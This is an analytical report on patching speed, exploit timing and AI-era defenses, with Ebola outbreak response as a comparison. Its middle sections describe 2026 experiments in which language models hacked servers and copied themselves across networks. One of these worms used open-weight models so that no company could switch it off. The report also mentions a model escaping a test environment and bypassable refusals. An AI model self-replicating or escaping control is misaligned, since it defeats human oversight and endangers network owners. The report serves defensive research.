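Once the emergency began, patching went much faster. NHS England worked with the companies that run general practices' computers, and by Sunday evening 3,486 practices, or 44% of them, had the patch. Some of these may have installed it earlier. Still, the episode suggests that part of the two-month delay came from a lack of urgency and from nobody being responsible for getting the patch installed, which a better patch would not have solved.

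### A time-to-exploit of minus seven days

Time-to-exploit is the interval between the release of a patch and the flaw's first known use in an attack. Google's threat researchers put the average at 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). For 2025, Google's incident-response business Mandiant estimated a mean of minus seven days, meaning that attackers first used these flaws, on average, a week before a patch was released (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

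The mean can be negative even when most flaws are first attacked after their patches are released. Suppose attackers first use four flaws 1, 3, 5 and 10 days after their patches, and a fifth 54 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, but a defender who patched everything within a day would have been in time for at least three of the five. A few attacks that go unnoticed for months can lower the mean substantially. Kutscher's summary does not give the median, which would be more useful to someone deciding how fast to patch.

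The figure also leaves out every flaw that nobody attacked. Software makers and researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 confirmed attacks on only 146 of the new flaws rated high or critical in 2025, though that was twice as many as in 2024. So the time-to-exploit for a typical flaw is infinite, or at least longer than anyone has measured. Defenders can't tell in advance which few flaws will be attacked, so they spend a lot of effort deciding which to patch first.

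A third problem is that time-to-exploit ends at the first known use of a flaw, which may be a single break-in by a spy agency. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for years before Microsoft learned of the flaw, so the flaw's time-to-exploit would be a large negative number. Yet nearly all of WannaCry's victims could have avoided infection by installing the patch at any time in the eight weeks between its release and the attack. For a threat that spreads by itself, the time between the patch and the first mass attack matters more than the time to first use.

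Other measures also suggest attackers are speeding up. Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is again much higher than the median because a minority of flaws have very long intervals.

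### How long organizations take to patch

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For the first time in the report's 19 years, attackers got in more often through software flaws than with stolen passwords. Flaws accounted for 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

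CyberScoop reported that the more than 13,000 organizations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. That median must cover only the flaws that organizations finished fixing, because a median that included the unfinished cases couldn't be calculated when only 26% were fixed. The typical exploited flaw therefore takes longer than 43 days to fix or stays open somewhere.

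*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) comes from Qualys, a security company that supplied more than a billion records for the analysis. It counted each flaw on each machine separately and followed it from the day CISA listed it. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was 9 days, unchanged from the year before. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Verizon measures until an organization has fixed its last affected machine. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) cites the same report's finding that 60% to 70% of the flaws were still open after a week.

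We can use these shares in the formula for critical coverage to estimate how contagious a worm could be before patching alone failed to stop it. The limit is 1 divided by the share of machines still unpatched. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the unpatched machines as a random sample.

| Time since CISA listed the flaw | Share still open | Largest R that patching would stop |
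|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 60–70% | about 1.5 |
| 28 days | 35% | 2.9 |
| Long tail | 9% | 11 |

An internet worm can easily exceed all three. At R = 100, the example used earlier, defenders would need 99% coverage, but Qualys found no near-term prospect of fixing the last 9% of cases, about 47 million.

Qualys argues that the workload grew faster than the staff handling it. The number of cases linked to CISA's list rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years, while the share closed in the first week hardly changed. Verizon suggested that this might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for patching, the fastest any process can go while people have to sort the flaws, wait for scheduled maintenance and approve each change. Qualys sells software that automates this work, so it has a reason to present the limit as a human one. Part of the growth may also come from scanning more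 machines. Still, the first-week share barely changed despite three years of extra tools and pressure from regulators, which is hard to explain by a lack of effort alone.

### The three-day deadline

The US government has responded by setting shorter deadlines. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive that tells civilian federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and postpone the others (CISA, 2026). Agencies have three calendar days to repair systems with the most serious flaws, disable them or take them off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Most previous deadlines for exploited flaws were between 14 and 21 days (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*).

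How long an agency has to patch a flaw depends on whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or full control. The agency has three days if the system is exposed, attackers are already using the flaw, and the attack either can run automatically or gives full control. Other flaws get 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next upgrade. Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines, so the final date is 7 December 2026. Companies that sell cloud services to the government face matching rules from the same day, under a notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services.

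CISA was already setting short deadlines in October, when attackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until that Thursday, two days later, to patch them. According to DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026), the order added urgency to a worldwide repair effort, though it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

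A three-day rule addresses the slowest stage, though agencies may miss the deadline without anyone outside government knowing. The deadline also starts only when CISA knows of an attack, so the first victims are already compromised, as the negative time-to-exploit shows. Agencies must therefore also check whether an intruder has used the flaw, since installing a patch does not remove someone who is inside.

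### AI-written patches

Writing patches is speeding up far more than installing them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. DARPA reported that the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and that the average task cost about $152.

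Those conditions were easier than ordinary maintenance. The organizers had prepared each program so that a system could build and test it automatically, and in many real projects that preparation is most of the work. Passing the tests also does not guarantee that a patch breaks nothing else. In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported a figure closer to normal practice. Its patch-writing agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and researchers had reviewed every one before submitting it.

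Events in 2026 suggest that AI has increased the number of known software flaws faster than people can deal with them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw reports multiplying while the capacity to fix them has not grown. It mentions that a backlog led cURL, a data-transfer program built into an enormous number of devices, to stop paying people who report flaws. Zafran notes that Verizon advised companies to prepare for a wave of patches for flaws that AI had found.

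Better patch-writing thus shortens one stage and adds work to the next. Cutting the 45 minutes to zero would not change Verizon's 43 days, because CISA normally lists a flaw only when defenders can already do something about it. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, and CISA's directive warned that AI may shorten the time they need to turn a new patch into an attack. Getting patches faster can therefore hurt defenders who are slow to install them.

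### Why installation is slow

Organizations delay patches to test them, because some patches break things, as the Navy had learned before Welchia. Restarting a server can also interrupt work in a factory or a hospital ward, so companies save changes for scheduled maintenance, often at night or at weekends.

Hospitals could not update some equipment themselves. The National Audit Office found MRI scanners with Windows XP built in, which the manufacturers managed. NHS England and NHS Digital judged the manufacturers' support to be often poor. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran XP on the day of the attack. A trust could have isolated such a scanner from its network, but staff would then have had to transfer the images another way.

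Other machines have no one looking after them. Kryptos Logic thought that many of the systems still catching WannaCry two weeks later had no clear owner, or belonged to people who assumed they were safe because the worm did no visible damage. Mergers make this worse. Infected NHS trusts tended to be larger than average, and some told the auditors that they struggled to combine the computer systems of merged hospitals. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and regulators' ratings of a trust's leadership, but those ratings did not assess cyber-security.

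Automatic updates avoid most of these delays by taking the decision away from the owner. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, a 2009 study by Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei, compared how quickly users of different web browsers moved to new versions. After 21 days, Chrome, which updated itself without asking, had 97% of its active users on the latest version. Firefox, which checked automatically but asked the user, reached 85%. Safari and Opera, which left more to the user, reached 53% and 24%. The organizations in Qualys's data took 28 days to reach 65% on flaws known to be under attack.

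A browser is easy to update automatically because it restarts in seconds and no hospital ward depends on it. WannaCry is weaker evidence for automatic updates than it seems, because the leaked attack code did not work against Windows 10, whether or not it was patched. Windows 10 installs updates by default and almost entirely escaped the worm.

Automatic updating raises the worry about central control again on a smaller scale, because a supplier that can update every machine at once can also break them all. In June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, attackers took over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to distribute NotPetya, a destructive worm that then spread within companies partly through the same Windows flaw. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 broke machines without any attacker. Suppliers can reduce the risk by updating a small share of machines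 first and watching for problems, which delays the update for other machines by hours or days. The system is still decentralized when many suppliers each update their own products, and a mistake by one supplier reaches only its own customers, though Windows has a great many.

### Hutchins's case for hardening

In September 2026 Hutchins returned to the subject in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, which criticizes companies that sell AI defenses against AI attackers. He argues that fast automated attacks are nothing new. The Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988, and Slammer and WannaCry also came long before today's AI. Language models are slow by comparison, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting.

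His second point concerns intrusions that people still direct by hand, such as ransomware attacks on a particular company. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first compromised machine to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Hutchins observes that this time had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot be the main cause. In a test he cites by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although the network had no active defenders. He calculates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. That part of the argument dates quickly, since the model is from April 2026 and stronger ones have followed.

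When software spots an intruder, a security team has to sort the alert and declare an incident, and other departments then decide what to do. This can take days, mostly after the alert, so faster detection would save little time. If removing the intruder takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29 to reach its goal, a defender whose AI reads alerts in a millisecond still loses. Hutchins adds that a defending AI has the harder job because it must weigh false alarms, keep services running and work out everything the intruder has touched, while the attacker only needs to find a way through.

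He recommends measures that work before or without a human decision. Windows can store passwords where an intruder on the machine can't read them, and give each computer a different administrator password so that one stolen password doesn't open the rest. Companies can stop ordinary computers from connecting to each other. For alerts that are almost never false, software can disconnect the machine immediately and let people investigate later, since reconnecting a computer is much easier than undoing a ransom attack. Most companies already own tools that can do this.

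The argument is strongest when the time-to-exploit is negative, meaning that attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Faster patching can't help then, but an intruder still has to move through the network, and hardening can stop that movement. Hardening adds no latency once it is in place, but installing it takes time too. Hutchins himself says that executives avoid it because it is slow, expensive and disruptive, which are also the reasons for delays in patching. Some of the measures he recommends have been available for years, and his still having to recommend them suggests that the defenders who are slowest to patch would be slow to harden their networks as well.

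### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hutchins's argument relied partly on the premise that most attackers had not taken up AI, and he wrote that he would be the first to raise the alarm if they did. That premise held for only a few weeks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC had predicted in an earlier assessment that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

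The agency's account of the attacks nevertheless supports his conclusion. The agency found that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes a similar complaint by the agency's head, Richard Horne, who said earlier in the year that far too many serious incidents were possible only because "the fundamentals are not in place".

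There are two reasons to be careful with "nearly all". First, the agency can only judge the attacks it knows about, and a clever new attack is more likely to go unnoticed than a crude one. Second, good practice includes installing patches quickly, which most organizations in Verizon's study did not manage even for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

Cheaper attacks also put small firms at greater risk. A small firm with an unpatched server could once hope that attackers would ignore it, because their time was worth more than anything the firm could pay. An agent that costs a few dollars to run removes much of that protection, so the slowest defenders lose the most. AI seems to have played a smaller part in the earlier rise in breaches. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, although Verizon's press release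 emphasized AI, and Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Both sources describe the period before the autumn.

The autumn attackers mostly used known methods, and known defenses work against those methods if somebody has installed them. In 2026, researchers built worms in laboratories that devise their own attacks. Such worms would be a harder test of Hutchins's advice, because a defender could not prepare for each method separately and would have to rely on limiting what an intruder can reach.

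## The AI-driven worms built in laboratories in 2026

Slammer and WannaCry each got into computers through a single flaw that their makers had chosen in advance, so they could not infect a machine whose owner had closed that flaw. An AI-driven worm instead uses a language model to examine each machine it reaches for weaknesses and write an attack to exploit what it finds.

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported the fullest test of an AI-driven worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The team, mostly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, kept the worm inside an isolated network and withheld its code and much of its design. Palisade Research and Anthropic tested related abilities the same year.

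### Many ways in and no off switch

A worm that can use many weaknesses makes critical coverage much harder to reach. Suppose ten different flaws are each open on 10% of machines, scattered at random. If a worm can use only one of them, 90% of machines are protected, which is enough to stop it if R is below 10. If it can use all ten, 35% are protected, which stops it only if R is below about 1.5. Patching one flaw everywhere would raise that share to just 39%. To get back to 90%, owners would have to reduce every flaw to about 1% of machines. In practice flaws cluster on badly maintained machines, which leaves more of the others fully protected, but a worm that can use more flaws is still harder to stop. Some weaknesses, such as default or reused passwords, have no patch, and only the owner can fix them.

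Defenders also lose a central point of control when a worm runs its own AI model. Most people use the strongest models through a company's servers, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. The Toronto worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it could start another copy of the model there, and infected machines without a GPU sent their requests to one running the model. No company could switch the model off, and there was no single web address like the one Marcus Hutchins registered to stop WannaCry. Once a capable open model is available, AI companies are therefore poorly placed to act as a single guardian against this kind of worm.

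The arrangement may still have a weak point, because machines with GPUs are much rarer than ordinary computers. In the test network, only five of the 33 machines had them. If defenders quickly isolated the few machines running the model, the other copies of the worm might have no model to use, unless the attacker kept one running somewhere else.

### Fifteen runs on a vulnerable network

The network imitated a company's, with Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited, and others were ordinary mistakes such as default passwords. The researchers released the worm from one attacking machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

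| After seven days | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Machines taken over | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

(The paper gives 73.8% for the machines taken over. That matches their share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified, not of the whole network.)

The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but took over the machine in only 44%, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. Once it had control, it copied itself 88% of the time. Repetition made up for the failed attempts, since every copy kept attacking and a machine that had resisted one copy might be taken over by another. The chain from the first machine to the last copy averaged about five generations, and the longest was seven.

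Guan and colleagues also set up three extra machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%, by reading public information about the flaws during the run. For two of the flaws, a single document with public attack instructions was enough. The test does not show that the worm can discover unknown flaws, and the researchers did not claim that it could. In the questions and answers that accompany the paper, they report that the worm can start using a newly published flaw within hours. Most organizations need weeks to patch one.

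The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had a weakness, none ran antivirus or intrusion-detection software or an active firewall, and each could connect directly to all the others. The researchers also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs instead of making the worm install it on each captured machine, which may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it otherwise would. In a separate test, that installation succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. Other choices held the worm back. It made no attempt to hide, and it used a modest 2025 model, which a newer one would probably outperform.

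### How much time the Toronto worm leaves

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Growing from one machine to about 17 takes a little over four doublings, so it doubled roughly every 30 hours on average. This figure is rough because the growth wasn't exponential. The number of infected machines first rose at a nearly constant rate of about three a day, then slowed as only the difficult ones remained. At that initial rate, the first doubling takes about seven hours and the fourth more than two days.

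The growth was linear, so extra copies did little to speed up the spread. Perhaps the copies kept attacking the same few machines because the network was small, or the shared GPUs limited them. On a large network with many GPUs to capture, growth might be closer to exponential, and the doubling time could be shorter than 30 hours.

In the logistic model, Slammer reached half of its victims in about 2 minutes 18 seconds. The Toronto worm still took about 3,000 times as long to cover half of a network of 33 machines. Slammer only had to send one short message to infect a machine, while the Toronto worm sent hundreds of requests to an AI model for each target.

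Five days is long enough for people to respond. If the worm got loose in the same network at six on a Friday evening and the staff noticed it at nine on Monday morning, it would have reached about nine of the 33 machines. The staff could disconnect the network without outside authority, which would stop the worm while they worked out what had happened. Waiting for patches would take too long, since the median in the Qualys data was nine days.

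Defenders will probably have less time. Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to speed the worm up. If requests to the model are all that slows it, making them ten times as fast would cut five days to twelve hours, and making them a hundred times as fast would cut them to 72 minutes. That is still about thirty times as long as Slammer needed, but at that speed a worm released at night would infect half the network before most companies had anyone awake to respond.

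### Palisade's replication tests

In May, a month before the Toronto paper, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models could set up a working copy on another machine. Their paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each attempt, the model had to break into a server, copy a complete set of model files onto it and get the copy to answer questions.

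Success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. None of these models could copy itself, because their makers keep the model files private, so each installed an open-weight model from the Qwen family instead. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, did copy itself and succeeded in 33% of attempts. All these figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up more than half of the runs for GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen model. Refusals offer little protection with open models, because whoever controls the model can bypass them.

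The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada and did not intervene after that. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three steps used different flaws and took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, an average of about 54 minutes each.

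At a success rate of 33% per step, three successes in a row would happen about once in 28 tries, so the run is evidence that such a chain is possible but little evidence of how often one would get that far. If each copy made a single attempt at the same success rate, R would be 0.33 and the outbreak would soon die out. For the outbreak to keep growing, each copy would need to make more than three attempts on average, all on machines it could break into.

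The model in Palisade's test didn't have to find such machines, because each copy already had the address of its next target. Each target had a single easy flaw and no other defenses. Air and colleagues measured only whether models can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would do it unasked, although one of Anthropic's models had already broken out of a test environment. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using AI agents to automate known methods.

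AI companies have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their release decisions. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Both decisions apply to the companies' own models, which they can still switch off, and not to open models like Qwen.

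### Anthropic's test on TV boxes

The Toronto and Palisade experiments both relied on powerful GPUs, which few household devices have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models could instead spread across cheap devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They concluded in October that small models might be months away from doing so.

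Zhou and Freeman tested running a model separately from spreading it. To see whether cheap devices could run a capable model, they split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. This version has 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 43 minutes and uses all 15 boxes the whole time. Smaller models need less hardware, and one with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of device they tried.

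The spreading test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones, with their success rate at setting up a model on a device rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

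So the small model that ran on the TV boxes had not been shown to be capable of spreading, and the model that did spread was too large to be the small replicator Zhou and Freeman were warning about. They acknowledged that they did not yet have "a full rogue replicator". They also called their results an upper bound because the cloud computers accepted connections without a password. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", pointing out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that the programs were instructed to spread.

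Kurtzer is right about what the tests demonstrated, but the warning depends more on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Even if that happens, matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test is easier than breaking into devices with some protection.

Model size is also still a constraint. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home, where it produced about 13 tokens per second. It obeyed simple rules but also issued a command for a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices. A model four times the size would probably have done better but left too little memory for the computer's normal work. Saxton tested only six prompts in one evening, but the test shows the choice a worm on such devices would face between a small model that makes mistakes and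 a better one that barely fits in memory.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on such devices to take days to double in number. The table uses three days as an example to compare it with the other worms. The Palisade row assumes that every copy keeps making new copies and never fails, which favors the worm.

| Worm | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
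| Code-Red (2001) | about 37 minutes | about 6 hours |
| Palisade's chain, if every copy kept spreading | about 54 minutes | about 9 hours |
| Toronto worm, average to half the network | about 30 hours | about 12 days |
| Worm on cheap devices, as projected | 3 days | 30 days |

Even a month may not be enough for TV boxes, because hardly anyone looks after them. The owner may never learn that the box is infected, and the maker may have stopped issuing updates or never started. The difficulty is getting fixes to these devices at all, more than doing it quickly, and someone other than the owner would probably have to respond.

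Internet providers are the obvious choice, as they were in the Code-Red simulations. Filters that match a worm's content would work poorly against a worm that writes a new attack for each device, because it may have no fixed pattern to match. Providers could still block traffic from infected addresses, and they would have far longer to list those addresses for a worm that doubles every few days than they would have had for Code-Red.

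### GovAI's survey and the four-month head start

AI could also make conventional worms more common. A person might use a model to find one powerful flaw and then release an ordinary worm that exploits it. The Toronto worm spread slowly, but an ordinary worm would not have to consult a model at each machine, so it could spread as fast as WannaCry or Slammer.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated this risk in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a paper for the AI policy research nonprofit GovAI. They considered worms that encrypt, corrupt or wipe data. They think the main obstacle for attackers is getting what they call an elite exploit, an attack on widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. WannaCry and NotPetya used one such exploit, EternalBlue, which had leaked from the NSA.

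Their risk model multiplies the chance that a type of attacker can release a worm by the chance that one is willing to, combines the results for five types of attacker, and multiplies by the damage. For example, if an attack has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion a year. They compared a world with no further AI progress to one in which a study finds that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Unless a question specified otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards.

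Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. They invited 33 people, some with expertise in cybersecurity and others with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and paid them an average of about $700 each. They chose the experts largely because they were easy to reach. Between 17 and 21 people answered in each of two waves, after reading a 16-page summary that left out the researchers' estimates.

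In the scenario with more capable AI, the respondents' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. In the risk model, which counts only the first major attack, the increase was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For comparison, Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

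With so few respondents, the numbers indicate only an order of magnitude, as Halstead and Righetti stress. The median cybersecurity expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better at developing exploits than the models the respondents knew. Halstead and Righetti did not think the threshold had been met, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they now consider both dates conservative. Since the respondents' dates were probably too late, they may also have overestimated or underestimated the damage.

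The survey also covered two ways to reduce the risk, which were to keep models on company servers with safeguards against misuse and to give vetted defenders unrestricted access to a model four months before its open release. The median respondent in each group thought that each policy would help, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and some argued that the eventual open release would undo much of the benefit.

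The patching record supports those doubts. In four months, defenders would have to use the model to find flaws, write patches and get them installed. If finding and fixing took a month, three months would remain for installation, which is longer than WannaCry's victims had. But Qualys saw no near-term prospect of closing the last 9% of cases, even for flaws that attackers were already using. Patches for a worm that nobody has released would seem less urgent, so owners might install them even more slowly.

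A head start still works as hardening, because any flaw defenders fix during the four months is fixed before a worm exists. Somebody has to decide who counts as a vetted defender, which is a central role, but much smaller than a guardian's.

### Which of the Toronto proposals depend on speed

Guan and colleagues suggest several defenses. Some work only if defenders react quickly, and the rest are forms of hardening.

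| Proposed defense | Does it depend on reacting quickly? |
|---|---|
| Watching the network for the worm's typical behaviour | Yes |
| Checking and installing patches automatically | Yes, for newly published flaws |
| Using AI to find one's own weaknesses first | No, if done before an attack |
| Checking identity and permission for every connection | No |
| Dividing the network into small segments | No |
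| Running less software on each machine | No |

Network monitoring would have worked well against the prototype, because the worm contacted other machines through unusual channels, added its own login keys and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. But the researchers deliberately gave it no means of concealment, and they warn that a real attacker could have the model delete logs or imitate normal traffic. Monitoring is therefore the defense that a better worm could most easily defeat, and it is also the one that depends most on speed.

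Sharing alerts automatically, as Vigilante did, would also help less against an AI-driven worm than it did in the Slammer simulations. Each alert covers a single flaw, so the worm could switch to another weakness. Vigilante's test also cannot detect reused passwords.

Dividing a network into segments helps against a worm whatever method it uses, because it limits how many machines each infected one can reach. In the test network, every infected machine could try all the others. If a company with the same number of machines put them in groups of six and blocked connections between groups, each infected machine could reach only five others. If one machine in ten had a weakness, each infected machine would infect at most 0.5 others on average, so R would be below 1 and the outbreak would shrink. If every machine were vulnerable, as in the laboratory, the worm would infect the whole group but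 spread no further. Guan and colleagues expect even basic segmentation to limit the worm substantially, though all 15 runs used the undivided network. Real companies can't separate their machines this completely, since nearly every computer has to reach the servers that handle logins and shared files, and a worm that infected one of those servers could cross between groups.

Guan and colleagues also propose adapting the prototype itself to find and patch weaknesses. Unlike Welchia, this tool would run only with the owners' consent, and they could limit its traffic. But it would protect only the networks whose owners chose to run it, and the owners slowest to patch may also be the last to try it.

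## Ebola in Guinea and Nigeria in 2014, and the 7-1-7 target

Disease outbreaks usually grow over days or weeks, which gives people time to test patients, hold meetings and send help. Guinea and Nigeria used this time very differently when they faced Ebola in 2014. Ebola causes fever, vomiting, diarrhoea and sometimes bleeding, and it spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. No Ebola vaccine was licensed yet, so both countries depended on isolating patients and on contact tracing, in which health workers find everyone a patient may have infected and watch them for symptoms.

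### Twelve weeks to a diagnosis in Guinea

The first case was probably a boy of about two in Meliandou, a village in Guinea's southeastern forest, who caught the virus around 26 December 2013, according to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*. On 24 January the head of the village health post reported five quickly fatal cases of severe diarrhoea to district officials. *Understanding Ebola* recounts that local investigators suspected cholera, which is common in the region, and that bacteria in the patients' samples seemed to confirm it. A week later a relative of the boy carried the virus to Conakry, the capital.

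The Ministry of Health heard about a mysterious disease only on 10 March. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran malaria projects in the area, heard two days later. As *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* describes, the ministry's team arrived on 14 March and MSF's European team on 18 March, and laboratories in Lyon and Hamburg tested blood samples. The regional office of the World Health Organization (WHO) at first suspected Lassa fever. On 21 March the ministry reported 49 cases, 59% of them fatal. Dixon and Schafer (2014), in *Ebola Viral Disease Outbreak*, add that the Lyon laboratory found Ebola in 15 of the 20 people it tested. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. (*Understanding Ebola* puts the laboratory result a week earlier, on 14 March.)

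About 85 days passed between the first case and the ministry's report. Nobody raised an alarm for the first 29 days. The alarm then took 45 days to get from the district to the ministry, and the ministry and its partners needed another 11 to identify the virus. More than half of the delay came after a health worker had noticed a problem. Bausch and Schwarz (2014) point out in *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease in Guinea* that nobody had seen the virus in Guinea before, so cholera was a reasonable guess.

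### Three days to an emergency centre in Nigeria

On 17 July 2014 a man under observation for Ebola in a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia, developed a fever. He left against medical advice and flew to Lagos, a city of 21 million people, on 20 July. According to *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014), he went straight from the airport to a private hospital, where he said he had not been near anyone with Ebola, and the staff treated him for malaria. When the treatment failed, his doctors suspected Ebola because he had come from an affected country. They isolated him, alerted the health authorities and sent his blood to a teaching hospital in Lagos that could test for the virus. He died on 25 July.

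The federal and Lagos State governments had opened an emergency centre by 23 July, with one incident manager in charge. The manager, chosen for experience rather than rank, had been deputy manager of the national polio eradication centre. The deputy incident manager was a senior official of the Lagos State health ministry who could call on the state's money and staff. WHO, MSF, UNICEF and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped set strategy, and the government expected every outside organization to work through the incident manager.

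The traveller may have exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital. More than 150 tracers in Lagos began looking for them and for the contacts of everyone who later fell ill. By 24 September, they and their colleagues in other cities had followed 894 people and made about 18,500 visits. That is nearly 21 visits per person, which fits a daily check over the 21 days that symptoms can take to appear. *Contact tracing following outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings* (Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues, 2017) gives a final count of 899 contacts. Other teams visited about 26,000 households near the contacts' homes to explain the disease.

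Nineteen other people caught the virus directly or indirectly from the traveller. Eight of the 20 patients died, including him. The last case was on 31 August, and WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October.

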